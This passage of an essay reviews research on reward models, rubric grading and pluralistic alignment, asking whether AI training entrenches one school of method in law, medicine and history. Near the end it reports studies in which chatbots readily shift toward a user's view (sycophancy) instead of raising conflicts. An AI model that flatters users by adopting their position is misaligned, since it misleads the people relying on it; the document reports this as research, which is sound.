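*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole loop, but for beliefs rather than methods of reasoning. In its mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and also listens to the AI, which learns from what the people believe. People double count because they treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

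Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. The group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1.

Below that threshold, private observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross it. Lock-in isn't inevitable for a model with millions of users, because the result depends on how the AI combines their views. If it averages them, each person's weight is 1 / (N − 1) and the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people must trust the AI more than themselves, however many of them there are. A first-year law student might trust it that much, but an experienced judge probably wouldn't.

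Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each simulation, a small language model played 100 people with differing opinions. Every round, these simulated people consulted an authority without knowing that it was summarising their own opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people had no new evidence to correct them, and real people may be harder to sway.

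For real-world data, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Comparisons within individual users gave results in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

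Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. It is even weaker evidence about schools, because it tracks what people wrote about rather than how they reasoned. If one user discussed abortion as an originalist and another as a living constitutionalist, the measure might show little difference between them.

### Many decisions, one model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a related problem, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, the second firm would sometimes disagree with the first and hire its own first choice, who is on average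 better than the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms can have good reason to adopt the algorithm and still end up with worse employees overall.

That result depends on competition, since two firms can't hire the same person, but two judges can adopt the same reading of a statute. A model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) fits professional methods better. In the model, people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an early run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option permanently. If they are divided into groups with separate records, some group will probably keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate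 records to leave society wrong about which option is better.

A treatment supported by mechanistic reasoning could be abandoned this way if its first trials gave poor results by chance and every hospital's model stopped recommending it. But Hedden and Raghavan also note that a little random variation in people's choices can prevent the failure, and they leave medicine to future work. Their model doesn't clearly apply to legal interpretation, which has no success rate to observe.

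Shared tools can also concentrate mistakes on the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would overlap for 1% of people. If they actually overlap for 3%, the ratio is 3. Systems trained on the same data generally had higher ratios than systems trained on separate samples, although their error rates were almost identical. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed, and in the image experiments, systems without a shared model had the highest ratios. If every clinic's software applied the majority school's method, every clinic could fail a patient whose case suits a minority school's method.

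Using several companies' models may not solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often gave similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though they still found some after accounting for that.

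### The case for a common method

Professions standardised their methods long before AI. Doctors have guidelines on which evidence to trust, thousands of students learn one account of legal reasoning from textbooks, and Connecticut's legislature told its judges how to read statutes. A common method has benefits. Two people with identical claims should not get different results because one judge is a textualist and the other a purposivist, and a patient's treatment should not depend on which doctor is on duty.

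Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes every decision. They also show that a shared system can outperform separate ones if it pools their information. In their hiring simulations, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best candidates. Firms acting separately came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. Pooling works there because every firm is estimating the same thing, but rival schools may be estimating different things.

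Another reply is that models change faster than professions do. A law school may take a generation to replace its teachers, but a developer can retrain a small model cheaply, as TherapyGym showed. Users can also ask a model for another method, as Coan and Surden did with originalism. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more varied.

These are strong reasons to doubt that a model's method would be strictly permanent. But a user has to know that a rival method exists before asking for it, and a student who learned the law mainly from one model might not. A developer can retrain a model quickly, but someone first has to decide that the old method was a mistake, and the people best placed to object belong to the shrinking school. The written record, including Scalia's dissents and Roberts's opinions, would survive, but experienced practitioners who can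 teach a method and grade by it are harder to replace.

Older forms of standardisation also leave more room for objection. A guideline has named authors who can revise it, and a court's majority has to answer a published dissent. A model's default often has neither named authors nor a published dissent. Whether that default becomes permanent may depend more on institutions than on the model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI models chose the carriers. The models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they stayed concentrated depended on the market's institutions, such as prices and ratings.

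### Telling entrenchment from a better method

A school can grow because its method is better, so growth alone doesn't show that it is entrenched. Randomised trials gained influence in medicine partly because they exposed treatments that didn't work, and a model that spread their use might be spreading a better method. Changing which school starts ahead should show whether repetition or a better method is driving the growth. If it is repetition, whichever school starts ahead will win. A method that earns more reward because it is better should gain ground even from a minority position.

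Suppose researchers train two copies of a model, one starting with 60% textualist answers and the other with 40%. The figures below follow from the arithmetic above, and the middle row assumes that textualist answers always earn 1.5 times as much reward:

| Textualist share after three rounds | Starting at 60% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward rises with a school's share** | 96% | 4% |
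| **Textualist answers earn more** | 84% | 69% |
| **Both schools earn the same** | 60% | 40% |

Zhao and colleagues' two runs resemble the first two rows, since the more accurate format overtook its rivals in one and lost in the other. Researchers could run a similar experiment on people by randomly assigning law clinics to a model that reasons as a textualist by default or to one that reasons as a purposivist. A year later, the students would write opinions without any model. If each group had moved toward its own model's method, that would be evidence of entrenchment. If both had moved toward the same method, the default could not explain the shift.

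Even then, the winning method might only be easier to learn or more persuasive. To show that it is better, researchers need a measure that both schools accept. Games provide one, and *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that reasoning before playing narrowed the range of moves models chose by more than better play could explain. In medicine, researchers could check whether patients did better as the method spread. In law and history, they could count errors that both schools recognise, such as misquoted statutes or misdated documents, but a method can produce none of these errors and still be the wrong way to interpret a statute or a witness's account.

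## Can a reward avoid taking sides, or serve several schools?

A developer could use errors that every school recognises, such as misquoting a statute, to define the reward as well as to test it. Rewarding only what textualists and purposivists both value would avoid choosing between them. Alternatively, the developer could give each school its own reward. Researchers have built versions of both approaches, but mostly to handle erratic judge models or differing personal tastes rather than rival professional methods.

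### Rewarding only what the schools share

Lawyers from both schools would probably accept a rubric that rewards accurate sources, valid inference, a stated method and a fair account of the rival view. But each criterion can favor one school, depending on how the developer words it.

The criterion "quotes the statute correctly" favors no school, because anyone can check the quotation. But "uses the relevant sources" can favor one, because a committee report on the park rule is evidence to a purposivist and close to irrelevant to a strict textualist. Similarly, Browning and Goldhagen could agree that an author had quoted a policeman's testimony correctly but disagree about whether the testimony belonged in the argument.

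Judging whether a legal argument is valid can mean taking sides, because few legal arguments state all their premises. "The truck endangers nobody, so it may come in" follows only if the rule bars only what threatens its purpose. A purposivist grader might supply that premise without noticing, while a textualist would say the conclusion doesn't follow. The developer can require writers to state such premises and then check only whether the conclusion follows. This is fairer, though it tends to reward long opinions.

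Asking for a stated method helps readers, but it favors schools with a name and a settled doctrine. A textualist can describe the method in a sentence, while a judge who weighs text, purpose and precedent differently from case to case will find that harder and may lose points for being honest about it. The stated method can also be wrong, since judges may reason from purpose without saying so, as in *Pulsifer*.

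The fair account of the rival view is the hardest requirement to score neutrally, because somebody has to decide what is fair. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which scored whether chatbots revised their positions in a "principled" way, concedes that annotators may disagree about which revisions are principled and which are capitulations, since the category already contains a judgment about what counts as a reason. The best remedy is probably to have purposivists mark a textualist's account of purposivism, and vice versa. Even then, a textualist might object, as Connecticut's legislature would, to discussing purpose at all when the text is plain.

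A developer can test whether a reward has a hidden preference for one school by collecting answers that each school considers good examples of its work and counting how many meet each criterion. In an invented example, 95% of the textualist answers and 93% of the purposivist ones quote the statute correctly, but 90% of the textualist answers and 55% of the purposivist ones explain the ordinary meaning of each disputed word. The second criterion is mostly a textualist one. A gap doesn't prove bias, though, since one school's members might misquote statutes more often.

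A rubric that passes this test would still not have neutral effects. It gives a sound textualist opinion and a sound purposivist one the same score, so it does nothing to change the model's default method. It may even strengthen that default, given Gai and colleagues' result about common and rare answers. It also gives a brilliant purposivist opinion the same score as a merely careful one.

### Leaving out what the judges dispute

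Developers can also look for common ground automatically, by scoring each answer several times and ignoring the scores that conflict. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) first showed how much the choice of judge model matters by training the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. Its score on HealthBench ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. The untrained model scored 0.257, so switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score about as much as training with the worst judge did.

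Their method, RaRE, uses two judges, each of which rates every answer from 1 to 5. It measures their disagreement as

d = (higher rating − lower rating) / 4.

In the medical experiments, RaRE masks an answer if d is above 0.30, a gap of more than 1.2 points. It replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the unmasked answers in the group, so training doesn't make the masked answer more or less likely. One version also gives more weight to confident judges, weighting each by 1 / (1 + V), where V is the variance of the judge's probability distribution over ratings.

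| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| **None (untrained model)** | 0.257 |
| **Best single judge** | 0.339 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged** | 0.307 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged and masked** | 0.347 |
| **DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence** | 0.330 |
| **DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and masked** | 0.364 |

Masking helped both pairs of judges, while averaging alone did worse than the better judge. But the result is sensitive to the cutoff. With Gemini and DeepSeek, on a subset of 1,000 questions, a cutoff of 0.30 masked 5% of answers and gave a score of 0.330. A cutoff of 0.35 masked 2% and gave 0.273, below the 0.314 with no masking. Masking so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so luck in individual training runs may explain some of these differences. On a science test, where Liu and colleagues did repeat the training five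 times, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues' judges were general-purpose models from different companies, and two such models can easily favour the same school. If both favour textualism, they will agree on a low rating for a purposivist answer. The mask will keep that rating, and training will make such answers rarer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' shared biases remain. They also warn that the mask could remove cases in which one judge correctly spots a danger the other misses.

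Suppose a developer did find one textualist judge and one purposivist judge. They rate the three answers about the memorial truck, and a careless fourth answer, as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Textualist judge | Purposivist judge | Average | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T (text only)** | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **P (purpose only)** | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **M (mixed)** | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
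| **Careless answer** | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With simple averaging, the group's mean is 3.0, so training makes T, P and M all more likely. With masking, the mean is 2.5 and only M becomes more likely. The mask treats the schools equally by withholding the reward from each school's best argument, so the model learns least from contested answers, where method matters most.

Yin, Huang and colleagues, in *RAR²*, remove criteria instead of answers, and they look for a judge that contradicts itself rather than another judge. The judge applies each criterion to 16 answers, five times each. Let B be the variance between answers in how likely the judge is to pass them, and W the average variance between repeated verdicts on the same answer. The criterion's reliability is

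ρ = B / (B + W/5).

The system keeps a criterion if there is at least a 55% probability that ρ is 0.5 or more. It also keeps the criterion if there is too little evidence, or if its weight in the rubric is very high.

This method raised scores by an average of 3.09 points for a smaller model and 3.66 for a larger one, compared with ordinary rubric rewards, across tests in medicine, law, finance and other professional work. Removing a similar share of criteria at random made the smaller model worse, so the gain came from choosing the right criteria to remove. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the new model's answers to 72 of 100 medical questions and 79 of 100 law and finance questions.

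The gains are good evidence that inconsistent judges spoil rubric training, but not that consistent judges are neutral, since a judge that rejects every appeal to purpose is perfectly consistent. Yin and colleagues found that when they made the judge always choose its most probable wording, its verdicts became more stable but agreed with experts over 15% less often. The verdicts they retained agreed with experts more than 95% of the time, but a third expert had already settled any dispute between the first two. A developer might still use the rule that protects some criteria to keep a minority school's criteria in the rubric.

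### One reward for each school

A conditional reward keeps the schools apart. Instead of a single score r(x, y) for answer y to question x, the reward model takes the school s as a third input:

r(x, y, s).

With the ten lawyers' marks, answer T earns 1.0 when s is "textualist" and 0.2 when s is "purposivist". P earns the reverse, and M earns 0.7 either way. M had the highest average, but it scores below T when s is "textualist" and below P when s is "purposivist".

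The model being trained must also receive s, so that its input specifies which kind of answer to write. In training, the program can pick a school at random, name it in the prompt, collect a group of answers and score them all by that school's reward. Every answer in a group needs the same s. Otherwise, a good textualist answer could be compared with a good purposivist one, and training would favor the answer whose school gives higher scores.

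The developer also needs to know which school each judgment came from. Experts can declare their school, software can infer it from their choices, or someone can write down the school's method as a principle.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for training classifiers that uses people's declared characteristics. The developer decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system models every individual who labelled the data, fills the seats many times with different people from the right groups, and predicts how each would judge a new example. It then reports the median of the juries' average verdicts. In the park case, a developer could ask for six textualists and six purposivists even if 90% of the available lawyers were textualists. The developer therefore chooses the jury's makeup openly instead of leaving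 it to who happened to be recruited, but the system still produces a single verdict.

### Inferring the school from people's choices

Many datasets don't record which school each annotator belongs to. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary reward models can then miss disagreement between annotators. The paper examined two collections of human comparisons between chatbot answers, in which annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs. Most disagreements involved matters such as the preferred level of detail or an ambiguous request, rather than mistakes. Yet in the first collection, a standard reward model gave its favored answer about the same average probability of winning when annotators were divided (0.80) as when they agreed (0.79).

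Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. In the truck example, T's scores would be 1.0 for 60% of lawyers and 0.2 for 40%, which gives a standard deviation of 0.39. P's standard deviation is also 0.39 and M's is zero, so a developer could see that T and P are contested. Zhang and colleagues found that their own distributional model identified disputed pairs better than standard ones did, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

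Comparisons alone may not determine such a distribution. If lawyers' scores for T and P follow bell curves, the chance that T wins depends on the difference between the two averages divided by the combined spread. Doubling both the difference and the spread leaves that chance unchanged, so strong and weak disagreement can produce the same data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels to tie the scores to a fixed scale.

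A distribution also doesn't show who gave which score. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) goes further by using records of which annotator made each choice. It assumes that everyone draws on the same few reward functions but weighs them differently:

r_n = w_n1 V_1 + w_n2 V_2 + … + w_nK V_K.

Here r_n is annotator n's reward, the V's are the shared functions, and the weights w add up to 1. The system learns the functions and weights together, then uses the resulting personal reward models as potential jurors. If V_1 rewarded textual arguments and V_2 purposive ones, a strict textualist might have weights of 1 and 0, and an eclectic judge 0.6 and 0.4. That suits a profession in which many people mix methods. But the functions need not match schools, and V_2 could instead capture a taste for long answers.

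A lawyer's weights may not capture how the lawyer thinks. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as having several priorities that can conflict, and as caring about rules as well as their outcomes. For example, a textualist may regret keeping the memorial out of the park but still not want judges to make exceptions. Researchers who ask only which result the lawyer prefers may mistake that lawyer for a purposivist.

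### Writing the school down

The simplest way to supply s is to describe the method in words and give the description to the reward model. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, worked out why this could help. Let Δ_s be the true difference in value between two answers under school s, and let a hat mark the reward model's estimate. If the model guesses that the school is ŝ, then

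|Δ_s − Δ̂_ŝ| ≤ |Δ_s − Δ̂_s| + |Δ̂_s − Δ̂_ŝ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were told the school. The second is the extra error from assuming the wrong one. For a textualist, T is worth 0.8 more than P. A model that grades perfectly but treats the textualist as a purposivist will estimate −0.8, an error of 1.6 that comes entirely from the second term. If one answer misquotes the statute and both schools penalise it equally, assuming the wrong school adds no error. Naming the school removes the second term, so the only error left is in grading by a known method.

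To test whether models can do that, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which changing the criterion changes which answer is better. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional facts and history, and another is discussion of the effect on the food industry. A small reward model they trained on such examples picked the right answer 51.1% of the time without the criterion, about the same as guessing, and 98.5% of the time with it. GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.1% with the criterion.

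A model can infer the criterion from a person's choices, so an expert need not supply it. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo guess each one from a small set of choices. The reward model was 52.8% accurate with no profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the real profile. A developer might therefore identify a lawyer's school from a few dozen comparisons, though real lawyers are likely to be less consistent than invented users.

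Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model to read a principle, reason about it and rank a set of answers. They trained it with 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. It ordered pairs of answers correctly 81.9% of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4.1 (82.5%). A version without principles scored 67.4%. They also trained a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests gently, using one written principle as the only source of reward. Its refusals became more constructive, without any new human preference data. A school too small to grade thousands of answers could perhaps write a page of principles instead.

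These results don't yet show that a reward model can grade as a textualist. Yu and colleagues' principles concern content, structure, tone, logic and style. One, for example, prefers clear language without jargon. The correct rankings came from agreement among four language models, and the researchers kept only those that two human annotators accepted. That procedure would tend to exclude a principle such as "follow the ordinary meaning", under which Gorsuch and Kavanaugh reached opposite results.

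Models may also fail to follow the principle they are given. When Pitis and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to give poor answers higher ratings, its ratings still matched people's ordinary preferences in 39% of chatbot comparisons, and those of most smaller models did so more than half the time. A judge model told to grade as a purposivist might similarly keep grading by its default method.

### Three targets for the park question

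A conditional reward can serve different goals. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals a developer might have for a model when people disagree. The model could show the range of reasonable answers, follow a chosen view, or give each view in proportion to how common it is.

A model that presents the range of reasonable answers is "Overton pluralistic", after the political term for the ideas a society finds acceptable. Asked about the truck, it would explain that a textualist would keep it out and a purposivist would probably let it in, and why. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if many people would agree with it. They warn of false balance, where a fringe view is presented as equal to a common one, and suggest stating how much support each view has.

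*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present the range of views, whereas an earlier system needed several models for different communities and another to summarise their outputs. But rewarding a model for covering views carries the same risk as the medical rubrics that rewarded coverage. A legal model could learn to name six schools without applying any of them.

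A "steerable" model follows whichever view it is given. Told to decide as a textualist, it would keep the truck out and rely only on reasons a textualist accepts. The verdict is a poor test of this, because the two methods reach the same verdict in cases such as the welded truck. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely models follow different organisations' decision policies. It found a similar problem in one domain, where models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how faithfully they followed the policy. A developer therefore has to check the reasoning, preferably with graders from the school in question.

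A "distributional" model matches the frequency of views in a population. If 60% of lawyers would reason from the text, about 60 of every 100 answers should do so. This is useful for predicting how a panel would vote, but odd for giving advice, because someone who asks once gets one school's reasoning at random. Courts do much the same when they assign cases to judges by lot, and lawyers often complain about it. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general chatbot should match. Federal judges, law professors and the public would all give different shares.

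Training for this target is also awkward because a single answer can't show whether the distribution is right, so the reward has to be computed from many answers to the same question. Matching the overall distribution isn't enough either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of equal size favor an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses the two rates. Its overall rate is still the correct 50%, but it is badly wrong about both groups. A legal model could likewise produce the right share of textualist answers while writing purposivist opinions for users who asked for textualist ones.

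Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on these goals. Among those that named both a goal and a real group of people to measure success against, they counted 18 attempts to match a distribution, 16 to steer and four to show the range. The groups were whole populations, countries or demographic categories, not professional schools.

### Small schools and unspoken methods

Dividing experts by school leaves fewer in each group. If four out of five purposivists accept an answer, the estimated acceptance rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. With 100 purposivists and the same acceptance rate, the standard error would be 4 points. Some schools don't have 100 members willing to grade, and splitting the textualists into Gorsuch's and Kavanaugh's followers would make the groups even smaller.

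Treating a school as a single group creates a different problem, because it can penalize disagreement within the school. In the training data for *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), each group's most popular option counts as the preferred answer and every other option as a rejected one, even if a large minority chose it. Used on textualists, that procedure would reject the views of a textualist minority, the same treatment that separate rewards were meant to prevent between schools.

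Experts may also be unable to describe how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues studied nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and market size. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, at first using only the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's written criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine, left one unchanged and helped one. Adding the experts' explanations of particular scores also lowered accuracy for seven.

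The experts wrote their criteria after the scoring, so they may have been rationalising. They also repeated only 37.5% of their scores when asked to score some proposals again about three months later, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this involved, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. None of the imitations matched an expert's exact score even half the time. A stronger model might make better use of written criteria, but the result gives reason to doubt that a model given a textualist's one-page statement of method will reproduce that textualist's grading.

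Examples of an expert's grading may capture what written criteria miss. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used a powerful model as the "expert" and trained weaker models to grade short stories and plans for AI safety experiments as it would. They measured how much a model improved when the expert graded everything. Training with graders that used a written rubric achieved up to about 35% of that improvement, while training with graders that had learned from the expert's full written assessments achieved 80 to 100%. In the story task, these graders also held up much better than graders trained on the expert's scores alone.

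Lin and colleagues' explanations failed where Ye and Benton's assessments succeeded, perhaps because Ye and Benton had thousands and Lin and colleagues had only a few per person. A language model's assessments may also reflect how it grades more closely than a busy professional's do. The practical lesson for developers is to collect marked answers with reasons from each school and use written principles as a supplement. Collecting those answers makes the shortage of graders worse.

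### Who chooses the school?

Once a model can reason by several methods, somebody has to choose which one it uses. An advocate may properly ask for whichever method helps the client, since the other side will respond. But a judge who picks the method after seeing both results is no longer following either one. The town official could use purposivism to let in a friend's truck and textualism to keep out a stranger's, with a well-reasoned opinion for each. Choosing the school before seeing the results, and recording the choice, would prevent some of this.

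Users may also want a method that serves them badly. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems for *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), and 62.7% ranked empathy as the most important quality in an AI therapist. A model trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety. A model trained for both won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. Language models playing patients judged these comparisons, so the results are a rough guide. Letting clinicians choose wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because their agreement about which of two replies was better overall was close to chance (kappa = 0.048).

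Following the user's school could also turn into flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* examined two leading models and found that both readily shifted towards the user's view but seldom raised a conflict of values and worked through it. The study is small, with three people coding the conversations. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* argues that developers should measure such side effects separately, because a score for matching a group's opinions doesn't measure what else the training changed. A textualist who asks for a textualist opinion should still be told when the statute is misquoted or when the best purposivist reply is strong.

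Some decisions allow only one answer. A truck either enters the park or stays out, and a doctor either prescribes aducanumab or doesn't. A model that only describes the schools doesn't help the official at the park gate decide. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system must choose one action. A developer would then need a rule for combining them, such as the Borda count or maximin. A single averaged reward fixes the balance between schools during training, where users can't see it. Separate rewards let the developer postpone that step, so a court or hospital can choose for the case at hand, give its reasons and face an appeal.

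The developer still has to decide what the model does when nobody names a school. In Connecticut or Australia, it could apply the method the legislature prescribes. For American federal statutes, it could show the range of readings and ask the user to choose, but an AI agent working through thousands of insurance claims overnight has nobody to ask. The insurer would have to name a method before the agent started and tell claimants which one.

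## Which schools deserve to be rewarded?

A developer who gives each school its own reward still has to decide which schools to include. Homeopaths agree on what counts as a reason for prescribing a remedy, and Holocaust deniers agree on which evidence to reject. If such a shared method were enough to qualify a school, the developer would have to train a model to reason like both groups. A stricter rule could be based on a school's results, the tests that courts apply to rival experts, or what philosophers say about trusting experts who disagree.

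### What the CAST trial settled

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and many survivors have extra heartbeats that begin before the heart has filled. These beats can trigger ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, expecting fewer deaths.

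The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, randomly assigned heart attack survivors to a drug or a placebo. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes the philosopher Jeremy Howick's account of the trial. In April 1989 the researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After about ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 among 1,498 patients.

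If cardiologists had written a rubric in 1986, it might well have given points for explaining that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents sudden death. A model trained on that rubric would have recommended drugs that suppress those beats and argued well for them. The trial could expose the mistake because both schools cared about the same outcome, survival. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was a harder case because doctors disagreed about whether the measured benefit was large enough to matter.

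Howick concludes that reasoning from mechanism is dangerous when the mechanism is complex and poorly understood. The philosopher Bennett Holman interprets the case differently, and Leefmann accepts his history of it for the sake of argument. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. The FDA and drug companies then organised a conference on whether trials could measure extra beats instead of deaths. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support and, in Holman's account, kept critics from debating the theory. The FDA accepted the easier measure, and the companies' marketing made a disputed inference look like a consensus.

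According to Holman, CAST refuted one inference, which some experts in mechanism had already doubted. Trials can also mislead. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's result to patients with other heart diseases, whom the trial had not included. Deciding whether a result applies to different patients usually requires some reasoning about mechanism.

One trial is therefore not enough to admit or exclude a school. A developer would need a track record, and could build one by asking graders from each school to predict the results of 100 trials before anyone knew them. The predictions would have to cover ordinary drugs as well as famous failures, because people remember CAST and forget the many cases in which reasoning from the mechanism was right.

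### Looking for results in law and history

In law, the obvious check is the court's decision, but judges belong to schools themselves. A developer who rewarded whichever school best predicted the US Supreme Court's decisions would be rewarding the school with the most justices, and might have to switch after a few retirements. Reversals on appeal have the same problem. A legislature's response is more independent, as when Congress amended the law on experts' fees after *Casey*. But it tests how well a school predicts what legislators want, which textualists don't claim to do.

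Researchers can still test the claims each school makes for its method. Textualists often argue that their method constrains judges. If it does, two textualists who read the same case separately should agree more often than two purposivists do. Textualists also make claims about how ordinary people understand words, which surveys can check. Purposivists rely on forecasts of what a ruling will do, and researchers can compare some of these with what happens. A school that failed these tests would have a weak claim to be rewarded. Passing would show that its method does what the school says it does, though a rival could still argue that the method has the wrong aim.

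In history, the closest substitute for a later outcome is new evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, when a sealed archive opens, historians may be able to check earlier claims against its documents.

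Researchers could also create such a test by holding evidence back. For Reserve Police Battalion 101, they might set aside any surviving letters that the policemen wrote during the war. Historians would predict the letters' contents from the postwar testimony alone, some using Browning's rule for self-serving statements and others using Goldhagen's. The letters would be imperfect evidence, since the men knew that others might read them, and there may be too few. The method can't settle a dispute about significance, such as what to conclude about slavery from the average number of whippings.

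### Training on outcomes alone

Where outcomes can be measured well, a developer might avoid choosing a school by rewarding the outcome and letting the model find whatever reasoning works. The usual objection is that a single score at the end doesn't show which of many steps was at fault, so learning from outcomes might take vastly more data.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it need not. In their model every step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner sees only the sums and fits a reward for each step by least squares. With n examples, its error in valuing a new way of reasoning is at most roughly

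H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, M is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage and is large if the new way of reasoning relies on steps that were rare in the examples. If C stays the same and the number of steps doubles, the learner needs about eight times as many examples for the same guarantee, which is a large increase but far better than exponential growth.

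The guarantee is weak when C is very large. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) proves that when each later step blurs the evidence about earlier ones, the data needed to assess a step from the final outcome grows exponentially with the number of steps in between. In a factory example with 10,000 finished items, final inspection can assess steps up to about 47 stages back if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, and 72 if it preserves 90%. This result is compatible with the guarantee because C itself grows exponentially in Emadi's setting. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates a milder effect, with step labels reducing the examples needed by a factor of 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

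Models can learn to check steps without being rewarded for it. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to assess mathematical solutions. It labelled each step and then judged the final answer, but only the final judgment earned a reward. After training on about 3,200 solutions, its score for locating errors rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. On a similar test with AI agents that use tools, accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues expect weaker results where knowing which steps are valid still leaves the outcome uncertain.

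In law the connection is even weaker, because two schools can disagree about which steps are valid. Jia and colleagues assume one true reward for each step, but a textualist and a purposivist would assign different ones. In the case of the welded truck, both sets of rewards could add up to the same total for "permitted", and outcomes alone could then never show which set was correct. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only a good estimate of the total. But which method the model learned would depend on its earlier habits or on luck, as it did when Zhao and colleagues' models settled on one format for their solutions.

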